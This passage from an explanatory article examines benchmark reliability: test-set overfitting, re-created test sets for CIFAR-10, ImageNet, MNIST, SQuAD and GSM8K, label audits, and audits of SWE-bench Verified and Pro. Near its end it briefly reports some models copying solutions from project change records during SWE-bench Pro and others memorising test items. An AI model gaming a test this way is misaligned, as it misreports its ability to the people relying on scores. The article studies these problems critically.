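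The bounds are more useful for comparing tests. Other things being equal, the risk of overfitting should be greater on a test with few examples, few possible answers per question and many submissions that receive exact scores. It should also be greater when people combine very different models than when they make small changes to one design. Researchers can check these predictions, although different explanations of mild overfitting often predict the same thing. ImageNet, for instance, has many images and categories, and many of the models tested on it are similar, so researchers can't tell from its results alone which of these factors did most to limit overfitting.

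The bounds also don't rule out misleading rankings. If one team exploited the scores and gained seven points while its rivals gained nothing, its model could overtake better ones.

For most public benchmarks, nobody can calculate the bound, because researchers run many tests they never publish and k is therefore unknown.

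## Re-created test sets: how much overfitting has been measured

Researchers can measure how much repeated use has distorted a test set's scores without knowing how often people have used it. They collect a new test set by following the original procedure, run existing models on it and compare the models' scores on the two sets. The models' developers never saw the new examples, so they can't have tuned the models to them.

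### What a drop can mean

A lower score on the new test doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the difference has three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the model's true accuracy on the population the old examples were drawn from, and B is its true accuracy on the population the new ones were drawn from. Test-set overfitting makes (old score − A) larger. If the new examples are harder, (A − B) is positive. The last part, (B − new score), is due to chance and is rarely more than one point with 10,000 examples.

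Nobody can separate overfitting from harder examples with a single model. With many models from different years, the pattern of the drops gives a clue. Newer models come from longer tuning on the old test, so overfitting should inflate their scores the most. These invented figures show the difference:

| Model | Old test | New test, if later gains are partly overfitting | New test, if its examples are harder |
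|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Recent | 95% | 87% | 90% |

The recent model's apparent 15-point lead over the early one shrinks to seven points if the models have overfit, but grows to 21 points if the new examples are harder, even though every model then scores lower.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and aeroplanes. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures filed under about 75,000 nouns. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated the process:

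1. They found the noun behind each CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common nouns in each category, which covered more than 95% of the dataset.
2. One author took the role of the students who had picked the original images. This author looked at the CIFAR-10 images for each noun, then chose similar ones that the dataset had not used, about 9,000 in all.
3. Another author took the role of the dataset's makers and threw out unclear images.
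4. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, in the same proportions of nouns as the original, and removed near-copies of existing ones.

They ran no models on the new images until the set was complete, so the models' mistakes could not influence the selection.

A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the team did the same for ImageNet. They collected photos uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 pictures at a time and clicked those that showed a given category. The share of workers who click a picture is its selection frequency. The team also measured this for some of the original images, then chose ten new pictures per category so that the spread of frequencies was similar to that of the originals. They released the two new test sets as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

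Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Some examples:

| Dataset | Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
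| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

These are large losses. Under ImageNet's five-guess rule, the best network's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a score between those of the 2013 and 2014 winners. The team equates the drop to about five years of progress.

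The order of the models hardly changed, however. The best CIFAR-10 network stayed first, and on ImageNet the original first and fourth became third and first. Straight lines fitted the scores well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. If the later gains had come from tuning to the old images, the corresponding gain on the new test would have been less than one point.

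The similar size of the ImageNet drops is also evidence against repeated use as the cause. The team's own version of the Fisher vector method, written for this study, lost 11.0 points. The best network, which followed years of competition on the old images, lost slightly less. If tuning to those images had caused most of the drop, the network should have lost far more than the Fisher vector method.

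This evidence can't exclude all overfitting. The team acknowledges that if any repeated use of a test set inflated every score by about the same amount, the results would look just like this. The slopes above 1 are also less reassuring than they seem, because harder images alone can produce them. The team illustrates this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty t and each network has a skill s. The network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

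Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising μ lowers every score without changing the order, and strong networks lose fewer points because their scores are near the top of the scale. The last column of the invented table above uses this formula, with σ = 1 and μ rising from 0 to 0.5. A slope above 1 therefore doesn't rule out a little overfitting.

The team suspected that small differences in how people chose the images had made the new ones harder. To see how much this could matter, they built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures:

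| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three versions, yet the choice of images changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks after AlexNet, excluding a few built to match AlexNet's accuracy.

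### A flaw in the matching

The matched version's average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original's 0.71, so its images should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was flawed.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times. The fair coins kept match the rigged coins on those ten flips, but they will land heads only half the time in future.

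Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are similarly noisy. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out unclear pictures, while the Flickr pool still contained many. If a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both score 0.75, the Flickr picture is more likely to have been lucky, and its true frequency is probably lower. In a simplified version of the problem, with n workers per picture, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which the share of unfiltered Flickr pictures is

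c / (n + c)

where c depends on how the true frequencies are spread. If c is 4, this share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. The original images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were less clear after all. Using several statistical corrections, they reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, then 4.6 and finally 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. They also found signs of the same bias in the first team's own data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

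This leaves only a few points that overfitting could explain, and other differences may account for some of those. For example, the correction doesn't allow for some workers being stricter than others.

The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13, by their calculation, to 1.01, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.10. So gains on the old test probably carried over to new images about one for one, and the evidence that they were larger there is weak. Even with a slope of 0.92, the 26-point improvement from AlexNet to the best network would shrink by only about two points.

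### The lost MNIST digits

A new sample from the same pool as the original would avoid most of these problems. MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest disappeared. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the makers had cropped, shrunk and centred the original scans. They wrote a program to repeat these steps, adjusted it until its output closely matched the known training digits, then used it to re-create the missing 50,000 test digits.

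| Method | Accuracy on the 10,000 released digits | Accuracy on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.05% | 96.81% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 98.39% | 97.98% |
| Support vector machine | 98.53% | 98.20% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.18% | 98.92% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.59% | 99.49% |
| Best combination of networks | 99.76% | 99.68% |

The drops in accuracy are small in percentage points but noticeable relative to the original error rate. LeNet-5 makes about 108 mistakes per 10,000 recovered digits, compared with 82 per 10,000 released ones. The ranking of the models in the study was almost the same on both sets.

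Some of the drop may be due to chance. If the 10,000 released digits happened to be slightly easy, every method's score on them would be a little too high. Even nearest neighbours, which has little to tune beyond the number of stored examples it uses, lost 0.24 points.

Yadav and Bottou think rankings stay reliable longer than scores because researchers compare models on the same digits. In their example, one model makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Only the first model gets 40 of the digits wrong, and only the second gets ten others wrong. Researchers could make up to 4,545 such comparisons and still conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate grows to half a percentage point either way, which is larger than the 0.3-point gap between the models. This calculation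 assumes that researchers fix the comparisons in advance, but it shows why a test set can remain reliable for choosing between models long after it stops being reliable for measuring their accuracy.

### Kaggle's hidden halves

Kaggle competitions already have a second test set. The organisers usually split the test data at random into a public part, used for the running leaderboard, and a private part, used to choose the winner. A consistent gap between the two scores therefore suggests overfitting.

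*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared scores on the public and private parts of the test set in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Plain accuracy was the measure in 34 of them, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In most of these 34, the average gap was within two points and about as likely to favour the private part as the public one. Five competitions had bigger gaps. One of them had not split its data properly, and the other four had very little data. One of those four had only 90 public test examples, and another used brain recordings from just seven people.

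The study did find signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps between public and private scores were more common than a random split would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions, and were least common among teams' first attempts. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. Among the best submissions to the four largest competitions, the gaps were no more than about one point, and in one case the private scores were higher. The study suggests using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

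A team can overfit badly even when the average effect is small. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with close to 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. One team, which admitted to adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of Kaggle, finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably.

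Entrants also know that the private score decides the winner, so they have a reason to avoid overfitting that most researchers writing papers don't have.

### Question answering

There is similar evidence for SQuAD, a language test in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new version four years after SQuAD's release. They sampled 48 unused articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages, with the text as it stood in June 2016, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation.

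Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models that teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a recorded answer. Scores on the old and new tests differed by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the models. They conclude that there is no evidence of test-set overfitting.

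The fitted line has a slope of 0.92, so a ten-point gain on the old test went with a gain of about 9.2 points on the new one. Overfitting would produce a slope below 1, but the scores don't level off among the newest models. Because SQuAD's organisers keep the official test answers secret, the public development set, which researchers use heavily to choose models, is a tougher check for overfitting. Scores on it closely matched those on the official test for all but three models.

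Changing the source of the passages lowered the models' scores far more than any overfitting from years of competition on the same test. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their own scores fell by no more than 3.0 points.

### Fresh arithmetic problems for language models

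With language models, a drop on new questions may come from contamination as well as from test-set overfitting.

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, then checked the match in several ways:

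- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is especially useful because those models could not have trained on GSM8K. The ImageNet study had no comparable way to test whether its new images were harder.

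Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so memorisation measured this way leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that imperfect matching between the two sets of problems, or a model's familiarity with GSM8K's style of question, could produce the same gap.

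Even models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had seen GSM8K too but could reason well enough to solve new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone.

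### Evidence from 2026

School arithmetic has since become too easy for the best models, and developers now compare them on long programming tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one such benchmark, DeepSWE, as 113 original tasks based on 91 open-source software projects. To limit contamination, its makers never added the solutions to those projects' public code.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent models on 89 of these tasks and on altered versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench. The altered versions have different starting code or different requirements, such as lowercase file names.

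Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points on the altered tasks, from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%. The better model lost more, and its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, as one would expect from overfitting. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the altered tasks are not a fresh sample of the same kind, since an extra requirement may make a task harder. Testing both versions on people, or on models that can't have seen the originals, as was done for GSM1k, would help show whether the drop comes from overfitting or from added difficulty.

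The same study found more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. It let four of them continue writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the test with their answers, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K's test set. DeepSeek's V4 Flash base model reproduced 0.8%.

ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, but only 17.2% when the study marked every reproduced question as wrong. That correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved many of those questions without seeing them first. Its real ability is probably between the two figures, and testing it on a fresh set of problems like GSM1k would show where.

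The correction also moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models on an average of 20 benchmarks. The reversal may overstate the problem, but it shows why contamination can distort rankings more than the shared use of ImageNet did. ImageNet researchers all tuned similar models to the same images, so any inflation in their scores was probably similar. With language models, one developer's training data may contain the test while a rival's does not.

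### What a faithful copy repeats

A new test set made by the original method also reproduces the original's flaws. In CIFAR-10, the noun most often attached to the aeroplane pictures is "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" is third. Recht and colleagues deliberately kept these proportions, because including more airliners would have changed what the test measured. A network that recognised military jets but often missed passenger planes could therefore do well on both versions. The new SQuAD questions, like the old ones, always have an answer in the passage, so neither version tests whether a model can tell when there is none.

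Good agreement between the old and new scores is therefore evidence against test-set overfitting, but it does not show whether the task was a good choice. To find that out, researchers have to examine the questions and labels or test the models on deliberately different data.

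## Audits of test questions: what a high score measures

In an audit, experts in the subject go through a benchmark's questions one at a time. They check whether the recorded answer is right, whether the question gives enough information to reach it, and whether the grading would accept other good answers. An audit can show that models score well for reasons that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

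The problems auditors find depend on which questions they read. Large test sets take too long to check in full, so auditors often start with the questions that models get wrong. This finds wrong labels and unfair grading efficiently, but it misses questions that models pass too easily. A random sample takes longer but can reveal both kinds of problem.

### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples to which a trained model gave a much higher probability for some other label than for the recorded one. Five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the two largest datasets. If fewer than three workers agreed with the recorded label, it counted as an error. About half of the flagged labels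 were wrong by this rule. These are five of the ten test sets:

| Test set | Wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 of 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 of 10,000 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 of 25,000 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | 2,916 of 50,000 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | about 5.1 million of 50.4 million | 10.1% |

Across all ten test sets, an average of 3.3% of the labels were wrong. On MNIST, the best methods make about 13 mistakes, roughly the number of wrong labels in its test set, so a further improvement might only mean that a model had learned to repeat the labeling errors.

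These figures are minimums, because the algorithm misses some errors. Experts checked a sample of ImageNet images that it had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them. This raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%, but more than half of the extra problems were images with two correct labels.

### Pictures with several right answers

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) studied these ambiguous pictures directly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models gave for about 40,000 images, half of them from the original test, and found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original images. One picture is labeled "picket fence", although the fence is in the background, behind people in wedding clothes.

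Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, traced the problem to how people had checked the labels. Workers checked each picture against its search term without knowing the other categories, and they had instructions to ignore other objects. The search term therefore determined the label, even if another object was more prominent.

A model can raise its score by learning which of several right answers ImageNet's makers tended to record. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "desktop computer". More than 75% of the pictures in this category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that recognised everything in these pictures and chose among the correct labels at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched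 it 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, an older network, matched it 60% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues found that ImageNet pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently, and that people asked to name the main object tend to choose the uniform. Models still answer "pickelhaube", probably because they have learned that uniforms are common in pictures with that label. That answer counts as correct on ImageNet, but it would be a mistake in an application that needs to identify the main object.

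To measure the effect of these habits, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels. Five people judged each candidate label for a picture, and any label that passed their review counted as correct. An extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. The stronger models already scored around 90% on the new labels, which may partly explain the difference because they had less room to improve, but the "desktop computer" result suggests that exploiting the old labels also contributed.

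When a recent model's answer conflicted with the original label, the new label matched the model's answer more often than not. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the best models' answers that were still marked wrong, and found that nearly half were correct but 40% were obviously wrong.

### Language tests that models can answer without reading the question

SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has a different kind of flaw. Its makers showed workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (the hypotheses), one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model has to identify which of these three relations holds between a premise and a hypothesis.

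In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program that was given only the hypothesis. It got 67% of SNLI right, whereas always giving the most common answer would score 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%.

The workers had left clues in their wording. They often wrote a false sentence by adding a negative word, and a possibly true one by inventing a purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men, the false sentence says she is "not" taking money, and the possibly true one adds that she is supporting her family. For true sentences, workers replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged such replacements, because their example turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

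Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word is tied to an answer with

log( p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer)) )

where p(word, answer) is the share of cases in which the two occur together. The result is 0 if the word is equally common with every answer. If a word appeared only in false sentences, which make up about a third of the data, it would be log 3.

They then divided the SNLI test into questions the simple program got right and questions it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second group may also contain harder questions, so the clues may not explain the whole gap. The model had learned more than the clues, since 72.7% is well above guessing, but its overall score overstated how well it could compare two sentences.

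*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) examined the same weakness and argued that each answer should depend on both sentences. Benchmark designers have found this hard to achieve. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting easy questions can create new clues. If someone removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence was true or possibly true.

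Models can score far above chance on some multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on answer options alone scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about pictures, without seeing the pictures or the questions. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model trained the same way scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a newer test meant to have fewer such shortcuts.

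*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that models could beat chance on six video tests without seeing the videos, by as much as 27.6 percentage points on one test. Removing the questions as well lowered their scores to about chance, so the models were probably using their knowledge of which answers were plausible for a question. That is a real ability, but it is not video understanding.

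A model can answer correctly without seeing the full question even when the test isn't faulty. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that researchers should also read the model's reasoning, because some of these correct answers come from legitimate reasoning and others from shallow clues, such as one option that is unlike the rest. Designers can then see which questions to rewrite, but on a video test, a correct answer reached without the video still isn't evidence that the model can understand video.

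### How SWE-bench grades a program

Programming benchmarks, which are over-represented among tests for AI agents, have no recorded labels of this kind. A computer runs the model's code and grades it, so auditors have to check the grading.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and another programmer fixed. That programmer also supplied tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests, and has to make its own changes.

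Two groups of tests then grade the result. Tests that failed on the old code and passed after the original fix check whether the model has solved the problem. Tests that passed both before and after the fix check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This method's weakness is that programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every possible correct one. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three developers rated each task, and the harshest rating counted. They judged that 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions and that 38.3% had unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

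GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to the new set being easier. The flaws in the original set had made models look less capable than they were.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers soon adopted SWE-bench Verified as a standard test for new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

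It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the model has to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, and the person reporting the problem wanted the diagrams to show them. The original programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A model could make the tool draw every diagram correctly and still fail, because the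 tests stop with an error if no function has that name.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, and the audit was unlikely to find tests that let bad code through. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. That is slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, though earlier models may have solved some of these tasks too. In one case, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

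OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. GPT-5 questioned them about each task for up to 15 turns to try to elicit details they had not been given. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and had people review the strongest cases. The method gives good evidence that each model had been trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI doesn't say how many, so we can't tell how much the contamination raised any one score or whether it helped some companies' models more than others.

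OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer but are made in much the same way, from changes that programmers made to real projects. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Many tasks had tests that barely checked the feature the model was supposed to add. One task required a wrong answer. To pass its tests, a program had to report that the number 3 was not missing from a list that didn't contain it, because the task's makers had copied the tests from a version of the project that still had this bug.

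Five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI also found it flawed and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then had them checked in two ways. In the first check, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30%.

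The flaws again included overly strict tests and missing requirements, but also misleading descriptions and tests that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered these lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best score, 80.3%, means passing 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can account for at most about 69 of these. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the model passed at least 56, and lenient tests can account for about 30. On either count, it also passed some tasks with other flaws, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement or reproducing the original fix from its training data.

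Models can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it considered broken in either audit, so outsiders can't check its decisions or recalculate the scores. Developers still report scores they know are doubtful. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published coding results with added notes about memorisation. They have also started to report scores on private tests, which nobody outside the company can audit.

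### From a score to a general ability

Correcting every label and test would still not settle how well a score reflects a model's wider abilities. Raji and colleagues would accept a score only as evidence of how well a model does a well-specified task, such as identifying digits, and not as evidence of general language understanding.

Freiesleben and Zezulka are more optimistic, as long as each wider claim has its own evidence. Applied to a model with a high score on SWE-bench, their steps look like this:

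| Claim | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| It would score as well on new tasks of the same kind | The model has not seen the tasks, which are a large enough random sample from one population |
| It would do as well on other programming tests | Performance carries over to related tasks and other metrics |
| It is good at software engineering | The tasks and the grading represent that work |
| A company should let it handle bug reports | The score reflects what the company needs, and using the model is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

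If one step fails, the later claims lose their support, even when the evidence for the other steps is good. Contamination undermines the first claim in the table, and unfair tests undermine the third. Even a sound version of SWE-bench would provide little evidence of how well a model handles the parts of an engineer's job that the benchmark leaves out, such as finding out what a customer wants.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which 160 models were used to predict life outcomes at age 15 for children from about 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These results show that such predictions are poor with the data researchers usually have, but not that life outcomes are unpredictable. The data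 had three times as many variables as families, and later interviews turned up influences that the survey had never recorded, such as one child's strong network of support outside the immediate family.

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that tests of general abilities are useful, because nobody can test a language model on every job people might give it. But they say a test of a general ability would need a theory of what that ability consists of and how it relates to other abilities. Psychologists have struggled to produce such a theory for human intelligence, and it may be harder for language models, which may not work in a comparable way. In practice, their position is close to that of Raji and colleagues. Both would accept a SWE-bench score, if the tasks were sound, as evidence about fixing reported faults in similar projects, but would want much more evidence before calling it a measure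 of general intelligence.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a misread score could affect a company's legal duties.

### When a flawed test still ranks models correctly

Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that their rankings matter more than their scores. This defence could hold even for a test with many wrong labels, and ImageNet provides good evidence that it does. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models before and after removing the label errors they had found, and the ranking was essentially unchanged. Shankar and colleagues also saw few changes in the order of their 72 models when they accepted any correct label for an image, though they warn that this may not hold for future models.

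Random labelling mistakes lower every model's score without changing the order, as the ImageNot example showed. To allow for flaws that favour some models, the formula needs a second term. If a share q of the questions is flawed, a model's score is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and b is how often it gets credit on the flawed ones. The better model can lose its place only if a rival gets credit on the flawed questions more often.

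Suppose a rival gets credit on 30 percentage points more of the flawed questions. This is how large a lead on the sound questions that would cancel out:

| Share of flawed questions | Lead cancelled out |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9 points |
| 6% | 1.9 points |
| 16% | 5.7 points |
| 30% | 12.9 points |

ImageNet has few enough errors that they could misrank only models with similar scores. OpenAI found so many flaws in SWE-bench Pro, however, that a model could outscore a much better one.

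Northcutt and colleagues also ranked 34 models on only the 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

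This reversal is partly to be expected, because a model that gives the wrong label for a picture can't also give the right one. The algorithm had also used ResNet-50's predictions to choose the pictures and suggest the corrections, which probably favoured similar networks such as ResNet-18. The result shows that larger networks were better at reproducing ImageNet's mistakes, but it is weak evidence that smaller networks are better at recognising what is in a picture.

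Uneven contamination is a more serious threat to rankings. Consider a hypothetical test with 420 sound programming tasks and 80 that require some unstated detail. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the others, for a score of 75.6%. Model B solves 85% of the sound tasks but has memorized the original fix for half of the others, for a score of 79.4%. Model B ranks higher even though it is worse at programming.

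Even random flaws make models harder to compare. If 30% of the questions give no useful information, the gap between two models shrinks by 30%, and researchers need about twice as many questions to detect it. Unfair tests can also make every model look weaker than it is, even if they rank the models correctly. This matters when a score is used to judge whether any model has reached a certain level. OpenAI, for example, uses coding tests to help decide whether a model is becoming dangerously capable.

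Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check whether the flaws it found in SWE-bench changed the ranking of models. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results and, where part of a test is cleaner than the rest, a second score on that part. If both scores put the models in the same order, the ranking would be easier to trust.

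## Statistical analyses of language-model scores

MNIST, ImageNet and SQuAD each came with a training set as well as a test set. Most competing models learned from the same examples, so a higher score was usually due to a better method.

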